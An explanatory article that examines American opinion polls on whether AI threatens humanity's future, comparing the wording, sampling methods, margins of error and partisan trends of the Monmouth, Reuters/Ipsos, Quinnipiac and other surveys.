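# Media polls finding that Americans see AI as a threat to humanity's future: what they asked, what they measure and how they were reported

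## What are these polls, and what must a reader know to interpret one?

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity, and news organisations have reported that most people think so. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Polling Institute found that 55% of adults were worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. In May 2023, the polling company Ipsos, in a poll for the news agency Reuters, found that 61% agreed AI could threaten humanity. The Reuters story ran abroad under titles such as Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a figure of 73% on 30 September 2026.

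The three pollsters asked different questions. Monmouth asked how worried people were, Ipsos asked whether they agreed with a claim, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The pollsters also found their respondents in different ways. Monmouth and Quinnipiac telephone people at random, while Ipsos in 2023 questioned volunteers online. These differences may explain some of the apparent rise in the figures, so a reader would need to work out how much before concluding that Americans have grown more afraid.

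### Media pollsters and the single question

A media pollster is a polling operation that a news organisation runs or pays for, or a university poll that releases its results mainly to the press. Reuters buys its polls from Ipsos, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the network's own poll. Universities run polls for publicity. Quinnipiac, a private university in Connecticut, pays for its poll in full and houses it in the Office of Marketing and Communications, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *About*. Monmouth's president credited its polling institute with raising the university's image but closed it, effective 1 July 2025. Leahy (2025), in *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute*, cited the rising difficulty and expense of polling and a poor fit with the university's strategic goals. The institute had asked its question about AI and the human race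 in 2015 and 2023, and the closure means it will not repeat it.

Journalists want poll numbers tied to current news, and pollsters cater to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* advertises "timely questions" for "an era of 24/7 news", and the release with the 73% figure opens with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Reuters published the 61% figure the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate about regulating AI, and the story mentions the hearing near the top.

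Pollsters call a survey question and its answer options an item, and they publish the exact wording and overall percentages in a document called a topline. Adding an item to a survey that is already planned costs little. Monmouth's topline lists the item on the human race as number 31, in a block of AI items between two sets of questions the institute had already released.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, asks some of its AI questions in the same words year after year. The topline that Pew Research Center (2023) published for its August survey that year lists the new answers to a question on how much people had heard about AI directly above those from December 2022. When the wording and method stay the same, a difference too large to be explained by chance probably reflects a change in the public. A question asked only once gives a single level, which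 depends partly on the wording. It can still be useful, for instance to compare groups who answered it in the same week, but it cannot show a trend, even when set beside another pollster's single question.

### Samples and weighting

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac gets such a sample by calling landline and mobile numbers that a computer generates at random. Fox News draws names from a national list of registered voters, so its respondents represent registered voters, not all adults. In January 2024, ABC News switched its full-length surveys from random telephone calls to KnowledgePanel, a panel that Ipsos recruits from a random selection of home addresses. Most such panels question their members online, so a reader learns more about a poll's quality from whether the pollster selected the respondents or they volunteered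 than from whether the poll was conducted online.

In an opt-in sample, people select themselves by answering an advertisement on social media or joining a website that pays for completed surveys. The pollster then adjusts the results to resemble the population. Researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost because, for some facts, good government records provide a benchmark. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples from the summer of 2021, each with about 5,000 adults, against 28 benchmarks on subjects like voting, health and work. The three probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the three opt-in samples by 5.8.

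Some of the error in opt-in polls comes from people who click through the questions as fast as they can to collect the reward. These "bogus respondents", as Pew's researchers call them, tend to click "yes". In the 2021 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents on the probability panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) reports a similar problem in an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024, in which 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

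In questions about AI and humanity, this error usually overstates alarm, because "yes" is usually the alarming answer. If 8% of a sample says yes to anything and the other 92% splits evenly, the pollster will report a 54% majority even though the people who considered the question were tied. The distortion is only a few points, so it could not produce a figure like 61% if most of the public disagreed.

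Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew's methods work, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that opt-in and probability samples may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a given topic, and that opt-in polls go wrong mainly on young adults and rare behaviour. Probability polls can also be wrong. All three probability panels in Pew's comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who take part in civic life also take part in surveys.

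Every pollster corrects its sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If women make up 60 of 100 respondents but half the population, each woman's answer counts as 0.83 of a person and each man's as 1.25. Real polls weight on many traits at once. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) lists those used for a Reuters/Ipsos survey of August 2025: gender by age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, income and party. Weighting can correct only for the traits on the list. If people who join survey panels are more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, the weighted sample will still be more comfortable with computers than the public is.

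### The margin of error

A random sample will differ somewhat from the population by chance, and the margin of sampling error indicates how large that difference is likely to be. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, explains that the margin is usually set so that 95 out of 100 samples should give a result within that margin of what a survey of the whole population would have found.

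Monmouth's 55% came from 805 respondents. If *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of people in a simple random sample, the standard error, a measure of how far such samples typically stray, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% margin is 1.96 times that:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 805) = 1.96 × 0.0175 = 0.034

That makes 3.4 percentage points either way, or a range from 51.6% to 58.4%.

Monmouth's own stated margin is much larger, at 5.7 points. The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, but weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', so the result depends more on which people happened to be sampled. Statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. Going from 3.4 to 5.7 points implies a design effect of about 2.7, so Monmouth's 805 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 300. The range for the 55% then runs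 from roughly 49% to 61%, which includes values below a majority. Ipsos's August 2025 poll had 4,446 respondents and a design effect of only 1.11, so its margin was 1.5 points.

The margin of error is larger for a group within a sample than for the whole sample. In AAPOR's example, a survey of 1,000 adults has a margin of 3 points, but the margin for the 200 Hispanic respondents among them is 6.9 points. More important for the polls on AI, the margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. It leaves out the effect of a leading question or a vague word, and according to AAPOR's guide, nobody can compute an overall margin that includes such effects.

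### The credibility interval

The margin of error has no straightforward meaning for an opt-in sample, because nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. Ipsos has therefore reported a different quantity for its opt-in polls, the credibility interval, which is also written as plus or minus a number of points. Ipsos' *Core Political Data* (2022), for example, gives plus or minus 3.8 points for 1,003 adults interviewed online.

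A credibility interval comes from a Bayesian calculation. The statistician starts with a mathematical model that includes prior assumptions about the quantity of interest, then updates it with the survey's answers. The model also has to link the volunteers to the population they are supposed to represent. If the model is right, a 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true figure; otherwise, the interval may be misleading. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) told the public not to rely on a credibility interval as it would on a margin of error, because there is no easy way to check the model.

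Ipsos' *Our Brave New World* called the statement fair, described the company's Bayesian method as one possible approach among others, and argued that blending volunteers from several panels, social media and rewards sites reduces the bias of any one source. AAPOR conceded that the classical margin of error is less solid than it used to be. So many people now refuse to take part in probability polls that these polls also rely on adjustments, which can fail. Both kinds of interval therefore depend on assumptions, but they differ in how much the pollster must assume.

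The May 2023 poll that produced the 61% figure had a credibility interval of 2 points. By August 2025, Ipsos was using KnowledgePanel for a Reuters poll on AI and reporting a margin of sampling error instead. The name "Reuters/Ipsos" has therefore covered two kinds of sample, and comparing results from before and after the change would mix the effect of the new method with any change in opinion.

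### Four ways to ask

The polls on AI and humanity use four main forms of question. The specimens below are invented, and all concern the same danger.

| Form | Invented specimen | What the headline figure usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agree-disagree item | "AI could bring about the end of humanity. Do you strongly agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree or strongly disagree?" | Both "agree" answers |
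| Concern scale | "How worried are you that AI could bring about the end of humanity: very, somewhat, not too, or not at all?" | "Very" plus "somewhat" |
| Forced choice | "Which is closer to your view: AI endangers humanity's survival, or people exaggerate that danger?" | Everyone who picks the first statement |
| Graded estimate of risk | "How great is the risk that AI will bring about the end of humanity: none, low, moderate or high?" | "Moderate" plus "high" |

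Ipsos got the 61% figure by asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. This format is quick, but it has a known weakness called acquiescence: some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Sincere people do this too, out of politeness or because they have not thought about the matter, so a better sample does not remove the problem.

Monmouth and Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, which avoids asking for agreement but takes the danger as given. Interpreting the results depends largely on what people mean by "somewhat" concerned. Someone who occasionally loses sleep over the danger might choose that answer, but so might someone who has never thought about it and feels that "not at all" sounds complacent.

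A forced-choice question measures which of two statements people prefer, and its result depends on which statements the pollster pairs. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll also included a question of this kind, asking whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone with little fear of either could still pick one, unless they thought to volunteer that they expected no harm.

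Only the graded estimate measures how big respondents think the risk is. Even then, "moderate" may mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that graded the risk this way, but the title omits the grade.

### Possible, likely, worrying, important

A headline such as "Americans fear AI will end humanity" can conflate four separate states of mind: thinking an outcome possible, thinking it likely, worrying about it, and ranking it above other problems. None of these guarantees the next. Most people would grant that a large asteroid could strike the Earth, but few expect it in their lifetime, and fewer still would base their vote on it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 2% might also reasonably worry about it a great deal, because it would kill everyone.

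The Monmouth and Quinnipiac questions use the word "could", which refers only to possibility, and Quinnipiac's "potentially" weakens the wording further. In the same interview, Monmouth asked how likely it was that students would be able to use programs like ChatGPT to cheat on their schoolwork, with answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". But it asked how worried respondents were about a threat to the existence of the human race, so its 55% doesn't show how many expected that threat to come true.

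Measuring priority takes another kind of question, because a respondent can be very worried about AI, crime, inflation and the climate all at once. To learn which issue matters most to respondents, a pollster has to make them choose. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a poll for the news outlet that asked voters to pick one "biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16. Survey researchers call the weight an issue has for a person, relative to other issues, its salience.

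Existential fear, in the strict sense, is worry that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Monmouth's staff wrote of "existential fears" when they announced the 55%, and their question did at least mention the existence of the human race. People who dread losing their job to a machine, or who no longer trust the videos they see, are uneasy about AI but not existentially afraid. They can still agree when a poll asks whether AI could "threaten humanity", as can people who expect extinction and people who only think it possible.

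## What did Reuters/Ipsos ask, and what does its 61% mean?

Between 9 and 15 May 2023, Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults online whether they agreed with a statement about AI and the future of humankind. Of these, 61% agreed and 22% disagreed, and Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) lists the other 17% as undecided. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported that 61% believed AI "could threaten civilization". The statement respondents saw was longer and much more hedged.

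### The wording

Ipsos (2025) published the statement's full text in the topline for a later Reuters poll, in August 2025. The statement began "The uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be so harmful" and ended "that it may risk the future of humankind". Respondents could agree strongly or somewhat, disagree strongly or somewhat, or say they didn't know.

Ipsos very probably used the same words in 2023. Most of its questions have a code that seems to end in the year of first use. In the August 2025 poll, the code for the statement on humankind ends in "Y23", while the codes for the new questions about AI and jobs or electricity end in "Y25".

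The numbering of the statements also supports this. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts kept up to date until January 2024, summarizes the May 2023 results for four statements in order: AI will have consequences that people can't control, AI is bad for humanity, AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future, and companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty. In the 2025 topline, the statements on control, harm to humanity and humankind's future are numbered 1, 2 and 3. There is no number 4, as one would expect if Ipsos had dropped the penalty question.

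The 2023 summary has "would risk" where the 2025 topline has "may risk". This may be a paraphrase, but if the original question used "would", people who agreed in 2023 were agreeing to a slightly stronger claim.

### What agreeing commits a person to

The statement opens with "the uncontrollable effects", which presupposes that AI will have such effects. A respondent who expects engineers to keep AI under control has no good way to say so. "Agree" is wrong for them, but "disagree" could equally mean that AI will escape control and do only modest damage. This problem affects some respondents, since 14% in August 2025 rejected a separate statement that AI would have consequences people couldn't control.

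The rest of the sentence piles one possibility on another. The effects *could* be very harmful, harm on that scale *may* put the future at risk, and a future at risk can still turn out well. Suppose that someone gives each of these steps one chance in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI will ruin humankind's future can sincerely agree with the statement, and so can someone who puts the chance at 90%. The statement also gives no date, so the 61% can include people thinking of the next decade and people thinking of the next millennium.

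Questions about likelihood produced much lower figures at about the same time. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years, according to the list from AI Impacts. That survey named extinction outright and differed from the Reuters/Ipsos poll in other ways, but the gap between 22% and 61% is so wide that it would be a mistake to treat the 61% as a count of people who expect a catastrophe.

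The wording also leaves unclear what would count as risking "the future of humankind". Extinction is the most literal reading, but in the August 2025 topline, the AI statements come directly after four questions about AI and lost jobs, electricity use, political chaos and artificial companions, so respondents could easily have had one of those dangers in mind. The statement doesn't specify who or what does the harm, either. "Uncontrollable" may suggest a machine that acts against its makers' instructions, but it also fits a technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it.

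Someone who agrees has therefore said that AI might have effects that no one can control, and that these might endanger humankind in some way. They haven't said that this is likely, that they worry about it a lot, that AI does more harm than good, or that anyone should stop building it.

Taken literally, disagreeing is a stronger claim than agreeing, because denying that something could happen means ruling it out. Few people know enough about AI's future to do that, so on this reading it is odd that 22% of respondents disagreed.

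Most of them probably didn't read it so closely. People answering a long survey tend to take in the general sense of a statement, which here is that AI is dangerous. If so, the 61% measures how many Americans lean towards alarm about AI, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as how many believe it threatens extinction. In August 2025, 24% agreed strongly and 34% only somewhat, which fits this reading because most of those who agreed chose the milder answer.

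### The other statements in the poll

Ipsos asked several questions about AI in the same interview, and the other answers help put the 61% in context. In May 2023, 68% of respondents were concerned about the increased use of AI. The table shows the results for the three statements that Ipsos used both in 2023 and in August 2025, when it interviewed 4,446 adults.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, May 2023 | Agreed, August 2025 | Strongly agreed, August 2025 | Disagreed, August 2025 | Didn't know, August 2025 |
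|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people can't control | 67% | 67% | 30% | 14% | 18% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | 61% | 58% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 52% | 47% | 16% | 31% | 20% |

In both years, more people agreed that AI could risk humankind's future than agreed that it is bad for humanity. Ipsos published only the totals for each statement, which don't show how individuals combined their answers, but the totals are enough to set a minimum. Assume that the same people answered both questions in 2023, and that everyone who called AI bad for humanity also agreed about the risk. Those people would fill 52 of the 61 points. The remainder is

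61 − 52 = 9

so at least 9% of respondents agreed that AI could risk humankind's future without agreeing that it is bad for humanity. If the two groups overlapped less, the share would be higher, up to a limit of 48%. For August 2025 the minimum is 58 − 47 = 11%. Because Ipsos rounds its percentages, each minimum could be off by up to a point.

These two answers are consistent. A patient can expect an operation to help him and also know that it could kill him. Similarly, someone might think AI will be good on balance, because it will cure diseases and make people richer, and still see some chance of disaster.

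However, the 11% minimum could consist entirely of people who hadn't made up their minds, since 20% answered "don't know" in August 2025 to the statement that AI is bad for humanity. The totals therefore don't prove that any respondent saw a risk to humankind and also denied that AI is bad for it.

Based on the totals alone, the share who agreed with both statements in August 2025 could be anywhere from 5% (58 + 47 − 100) to 47%. The figure is probably near the top of that range, since people who dislike AI will tend to agree with most criticisms of it, but only the individual answers would show the exact share.

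The same subtraction works for the statement about control. In August 2025, 67% agreed that AI *will* have consequences people can't control, and 58% that such effects *could* endanger humankind. At least 9% therefore expected uncontrollable consequences without agreeing that they could endanger humankind. They may have been thinking of something like the unplanned effects of social media.

In August 2025, 68% agreed that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, 10 points more than agreed with the statement on humankind. A politician who wants to regulate AI can therefore find majority support, including from many people with more ordinary worries.

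People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised all of these figures somewhat, but respondents didn't agree with everything. In the same set of statements, only 36% agreed that AI will improve education, and 37% that it could one day be a source of companionship or emotional support.

The 58% is harder to compare with the poll's questions about specific worries. In August 2025, 77% were concerned about rivals of the United States using AI to cause political chaos, and 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Those questions had no "don't know" option, whereas the statement on humankind had one and a fifth of respondents chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% agreed with the statement on humankind and 72% were concerned about jobs. A reader therefore can't rank the two dangers by comparing 71% with 58%. The adjusted figures don't show that people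 worry about both equally either, because agreeing with a statement is different from being concerned.

Some of the poll's other topics are a better benchmark, because Ipsos offered the same answer options for them. In August 2025, 57% agreed that American democracy is in danger of failing, and 62% agreed that climate change is making extreme heatwaves in the United States more frequent. So agreement near 60% with a grave statement is fairly ordinary in this survey.

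The AI statement stands out because the parties differ so little on it. On AI and humankind, 65% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 7 points, compared with 82% and 37% on democracy, a gap of 45 points.

### From 61% to 58%

The Reuters story by Lange and Alper on the August 2025 poll led with jobs and left out the statement on humankind. The 58% agreement with that statement is still valuable for judging whether Americans have become more afraid, because media pollsters rarely repeat this kind of question. Taken at face value, agreement fell by 3 points in 27 months.

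The test for whether chance could explain such a difference combines the two margins, which were 2 points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2025:

√(2² + 1.5²) = √6.25 = 2.5

A fall of 3 points is just outside this combined margin, so it would narrowly count as statistically significant. But the published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded difference between the samples could be anything from about 2 points, which chance could easily produce, to about 4, which it would rarely produce.

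The bigger difficulty is Ipsos's switch to KnowledgePanel. News reports described the 2023 poll only as an online poll, which could mean either KnowledgePanel or an opt-in sample, but the "credibility interval" in Ars Technica's *Poll* (2023) suggests an opt-in sample. Ipsos's *What the Future* (2023), based on a survey from the following month, also gives a credibility interval of 3.6 points for 1,120 adults interviewed online.

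In a later survey on AI, Ipsos (2025) said it drew one of its online samples from its own panels, partners' panels and "river sampling", which recruits people through links and advertisements while they are browsing. It described the KnowledgePanel respondents as a separate sample. The people polled for the 61% figure were therefore almost certainly volunteers.

This change could produce a fall of 3 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose that real agreement was 58% in both years, and that a share *b* of the 2023 sample clicked "agree" regardless of the statement. Then

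*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.58 = 0.61

which gives *b* = 0.03/0.42, or about 7%. That is close to the 8% of opt-in respondents who said yes to almost anything in Pew's comparison of samples from 2021.

However, the idea doesn't fit all the results. Careless clicking on that scale should also have made agreement about uncontrollable consequences about 2 points higher in 2023 than in 2025, but it was 67% both times. It should have made disagreement about humankind lower in 2023, because the careless respondents would always have agreed, but disagreement was higher that year, at 22% compared with 20%.

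The main change between the two polls was a rise, from 17% to 22%, in the share who said they didn't know or skipped the question. Agreement fell by 3 points and disagreement by 2. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% agreed in 2023 (61/83) and 74% in 2025 (58/78).

So the balance of opinion hardly moved. Members of KnowledgePanel may be more willing than paid volunteers to say they don't know, or the two questionnaires may have displayed the "don't know" option differently. More Americans may also have become unsure. To separate these explanations, Ipsos would have had to ask both kinds of sample about the statement in the same month.

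Agreement that AI is bad for humanity fell further, from 52% to 47%. That drop is twice the combined margin of error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the change of sample might. Agreement did not rise for any of the three repeated statements, even though AI became far more capable and more widely used in those two years. The change of sample could have masked a small rise in alarm, but a large rise would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

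### Republicans and Democrats change places

The evidence of a real change within the two parties is better. The technology site TechSpot reported that 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed with the statement in May 2023, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Even if the sample had contained only 1,000 voters for each man, chance would account for a gap of only about 4 points. Reuters also found that 32% of evangelical Christians agreed strongly, compared with 24% of other Christians.

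By August 2025, Democrats were more alarmed than Republicans, with 65% agreeing, compared with 58% of Republicans and 57% of independents. The overall figure was only 58% because about 500 respondents belonged to none of these groups, and a smaller share of them agreed. Here too, the 7-point gap between the parties was larger than the roughly 4 points that chance would account for.

The categories don't match exactly, because how someone voted in 2020 can differ from the party they identify with in 2025, and some Trump voters call themselves independents. But a 10-point lead on the Republican side became a 7-point lead on the Democratic side, and a new kind of sample would not normally push the two parties in opposite directions. The small fall in the total may therefore be the net result of two larger changes that mostly cancelled out.

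Ipsos didn't ask people why they answered as they did. One possible reason is that the presidency passed from Biden to Trump between the two polls, and Americans tend to be gloomier about the country's direction when the party they oppose is in charge. If so, their answers about humankind's future depend partly on who is president.

### The poll of June 2026

Ipsos polled 4,531 adults on AI for Reuters again from 3 to 8 June 2026, using KnowledgePanel. The results that Ipsos (2026) first released don't include the statement on humankind, though the company held some questions back for later. In those results, 73% of adults were concerned about the increased use of AI, including 38% of all adults who were "very" concerned. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) called the 73% slightly higher than the 68% of 2023. The 5-point rise is well outside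 the combined margin of error of 2.5 points, but Ipsos also switched from volunteers to a probability panel between the two polls.

As in 2025, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 80% to 71%. The gap was wider in the share who were very concerned, at 47% to 32%. In a fuller release of the same poll, Ipsos (2026) reported that 36% of adults thought the idea that rapid growth in AI use is mainly good for the country described their view at least somewhat well. The figure was 45% among Republicans and 30% among Democrats.

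The 73% measures concern about "the increased use of AI", which covers everything from homework to warfare, so it can't substitute for a third reading on humankind's future or show that existential fear has grown. Many respondents had a more immediate reason for concern. In the same poll, 75% were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions, and 53% that it would put them or someone in their household out of work.

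## What did Monmouth's question show in 2015 and 2023?

Eight years before the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Monmouth asked Americans more bluntly how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that 44% were worried and 55% were not. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute repeated the question in January 2023, 55% were worried and 44% were not.

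| Answer | 30 March to 2 April 2015 | 26 to 30 January 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% | +2 |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know (only if volunteered) | 1% | 0% | −1 |
| Adults interviewed by telephone | 1,005 | 805 | |

### Worry about the human race

Monmouth's wording refers to the existence of the human race, which losing one's job doesn't threaten, so it comes much closer than Ipsos's to measuring existential fear in the strict sense. It also specifies machines with AI as the source of the danger.

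Monmouth's question is still about worry rather than belief. Anyone worried that something could happen must think it possible, so if the answers are taken at face value, at least 55% of respondents in 2023 thought AI could threaten human existence. The share could be above 83%, since some of the 16% who were "not at all" worried may have thought the threat was real but centuries away.

Readers easily miss this distinction. The day after Monmouth released the 2023 results, *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarised them as 55% saying that AI could eventually pose an existential threat. The share who believe this is probably higher, because the 55% includes only people who were worried about it. More than half of those people were only "somewhat" worried, which the summary leaves out.

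Before asking about AI, Monmouth's interviewers in both years described it as the ability of machines to carry out thought processes similar to humans', sometimes called "computers being able to think for themselves". Stein-Perlman suggested that this relatively scary definition might be one reason why Monmouth got more negative answers than other pollsters. The definition may well have raised worry, but it can't easily explain the rise between the two polls because it stayed the same.

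In 2015, 30% of respondents told Monmouth that they had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". They had only the poll's definition to go on when the interviewer asked them, a few minutes later, whether AI might threaten the existence of the human race. Only 1% of the whole sample said they didn't know. Many of the other answers must have been what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which people with no prior opinion make up on the spot. By 2023 the share who had never heard the term had fallen to 9%, so that year's results probably include fewer non-attitudes.

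### Is the rise larger than chance would produce?

The two margins of error that Monmouth printed, 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, aren't comparable. Only the 2023 margin takes account of the precision lost to weighting. If weighting cost the 2015 poll as much as it cost the 2023 one, a design effect of about 2.7, the 2015 margin should have been

3.1 × √2.7 = 5.1

and the combined margin for the difference between the polls is

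√(5.1² + 5.7²) = 7.6

The rise of 11 points is well outside that, and would still be outside it if rounding took off a point or two. So worry very probably did increase between 2015 and 2023, though the 95% range for the increase is wide, from about 3 points to about 19. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for the majority that made the news, because the margin of error on the 55% extends down to 49%.

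The increase also appears wherever one draws the line between worried and not worried. The share who were very worried rose by 9 points, and the share who were at least a little worried (everyone except those who answered "not at all" or "don't know") rose by 11. Few people can have jumped from one end of the scale to the other. This pattern is what one would see if roughly a tenth of the public moved up one step at each point on the scale.

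Monmouth's sampling changed between the two polls. It reached 70% of its respondents on landlines in 2015 but 35% in 2023, when it also drew 152 people from a list and 84 from a panel of people who had taken its earlier polls. Weighting by age, education and other traits should correct for much of this. Most of the other answers hardly changed, which is the best reason to doubt that the new sampling caused the rise.

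### Older people worried more

In 2023, worry was most common among the oldest respondents. Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023) mistakenly says that concern "decreases with age", but the numbers beside that statement show it increasing.

| Age | Worried, 2015 | Worried, 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 42% | 46% | +4 |
| 35 to 54 | 43% | 55% | +12 |
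| 55 and over | 49% | 61% | +12 |

The age groups are too small to show whether worry rose less among young adults than among older ones. If the interviews were spread across ages roughly as the weighted sample was, the margin of error on each group's change is around 13 points, so young adults' views may have changed as much as everyone else's or not at all. The 15-point gap between the oldest and youngest groups in 2023 is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

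The ageing of the population explains almost none of the overall rise. People of 55 and over went from 32% of Monmouth's weighted sample to 39%. Applying the 2023 age mix to the 2015 answers gives

0.28 × 42 + 0.33 × 43 + 0.39 × 49 = 45%

which is about half a point more than the same sum gives with the 2015 mix.

The rise in worry fits a general change of mood better than it fits people learning about AI from the news and becoming alarmed. The share who had heard "a lot" about recent developments rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in 2023, and from 12% to 45% among adults under 35. But worry didn't depend much on how much people had heard in either year. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If those rates had held, 43% of the better-informed public of 2023 would have been worried. Worry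 must therefore have risen both among people who followed the subject and among people who didn't.

Education divided people far more sharply in the 2015 poll. Of respondents with a high school education or less, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. People who relied less on technology in their daily lives were also more worried.

### What stayed the same

Monmouth repeated several broader questions about AI, and opinion on those barely changed.

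| View of AI | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It would do more good than harm to society | 11% | 9% |
| It would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| It would do about equal amounts of each | 43% | 46% |
| It will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| It will hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% |

The question about good and harm goes back further, to 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports found that 20% expected more good than harm, 29% equal amounts and 39% more harm. Monmouth correctly described the public as more pessimistic now than a generation ago, but the share expecting more harm has been close to 40% for 36 years. The share expecting more good fell, while the share expecting equal amounts grew.

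Americans became more worried about the human race without coming to think worse of AI overall. In 2015, the 44% who were worried and the 42% who expected AI to do more harm than good could have been nearly the same people, so the worry could have been just general dislike of AI. In 2023, at least 14% of adults (55 − 41) were worried about human existence without expecting AI to do more harm than good, so general dislike could no longer explain all of the worry.

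One other answer became more negative. The share who thought it a bad idea to use armed drones that decide which buildings to attack rose from 54% to 63%, just outside the margin of error. Views of the other four uses that Monmouth asked about in both years, including robotic nurses and self-driving delivery trucks, changed by less than that margin. With nine repeated questions on attitudes to AI, it would not be surprising for one change to exceed the margin by chance. Still, the two answers that changed were to the questions most obviously about machines killing people.

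Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. In Monmouth's published 2015 questionnaire, the question about the human race came directly after those about the uses of AI. In 2023, respondents answered new questions about ChatGPT, machine-written news and students cheating before they reached it. The last of the new questions, immediately before the one about the human race, was whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices. That comparison may have primed people to think of AI as hazardous. The questions about society, jobs and quality of life, whose results held steady, came before all the new ones.

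The questions about ChatGPT and cheating don't seem to have soured people generally, because support for robotic nurses and delivery trucks rose slightly. But the question on regulation came after the ones about nurses and trucks, so those results can't rule out an effect from it. Monmouth could have measured that effect by leaving the regulation question out for a random half of the sample. Without such a test, some of the 11-point change may be due to the questionnaire.

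### The timing of the 2023 poll

Monmouth's interviewers finished on 30 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then 60% of adults had heard of products like it. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-4, a much more capable successor, until March. The public warnings also came later. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

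Monmouth's 55% dates from January, before any of this, so it doesn't reflect whatever effect the warnings had. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden jump that year in the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. Monmouth took no comparable reading of Americans after the spring of 2023. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in April how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That is lower than Monmouth's January figure, but "will cause the end" is much stronger than "could eventually pose a threat", so comparing them doesn't tell us which way opinion was moving.

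### Half the public in 2017

Other pollsters had found widespread alarm well before ChatGPT. From 30 March to 1 April 2017, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults online whether they agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. Half agreed and 31% disagreed, leaving 19% with no opinion.

The poll's other answers make this result hard to believe if taken literally. A literal reading would also be extraordinary, because anyone who agreed would have to rank AI above nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and in 2017 hardly any of the systems that now alarm people existed. *Op-ed*, a commentary on the poll (Scherer, 2017), reports that 38% considered AI unsafe and 39% wanted to decrease reliance on it. At least 12% of respondents (50 − 38) therefore agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat without calling it unsafe. Another 31% said that the prospect of robots causing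 mass unemployment made them *more* likely to support AI research, an answer Scherer marked with two question marks.

Some of these people may have had unusual opinions, but more of them were probably agreeing with whatever was on the screen or answering questions about something they had never thought about. Nearly half the sample had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI.

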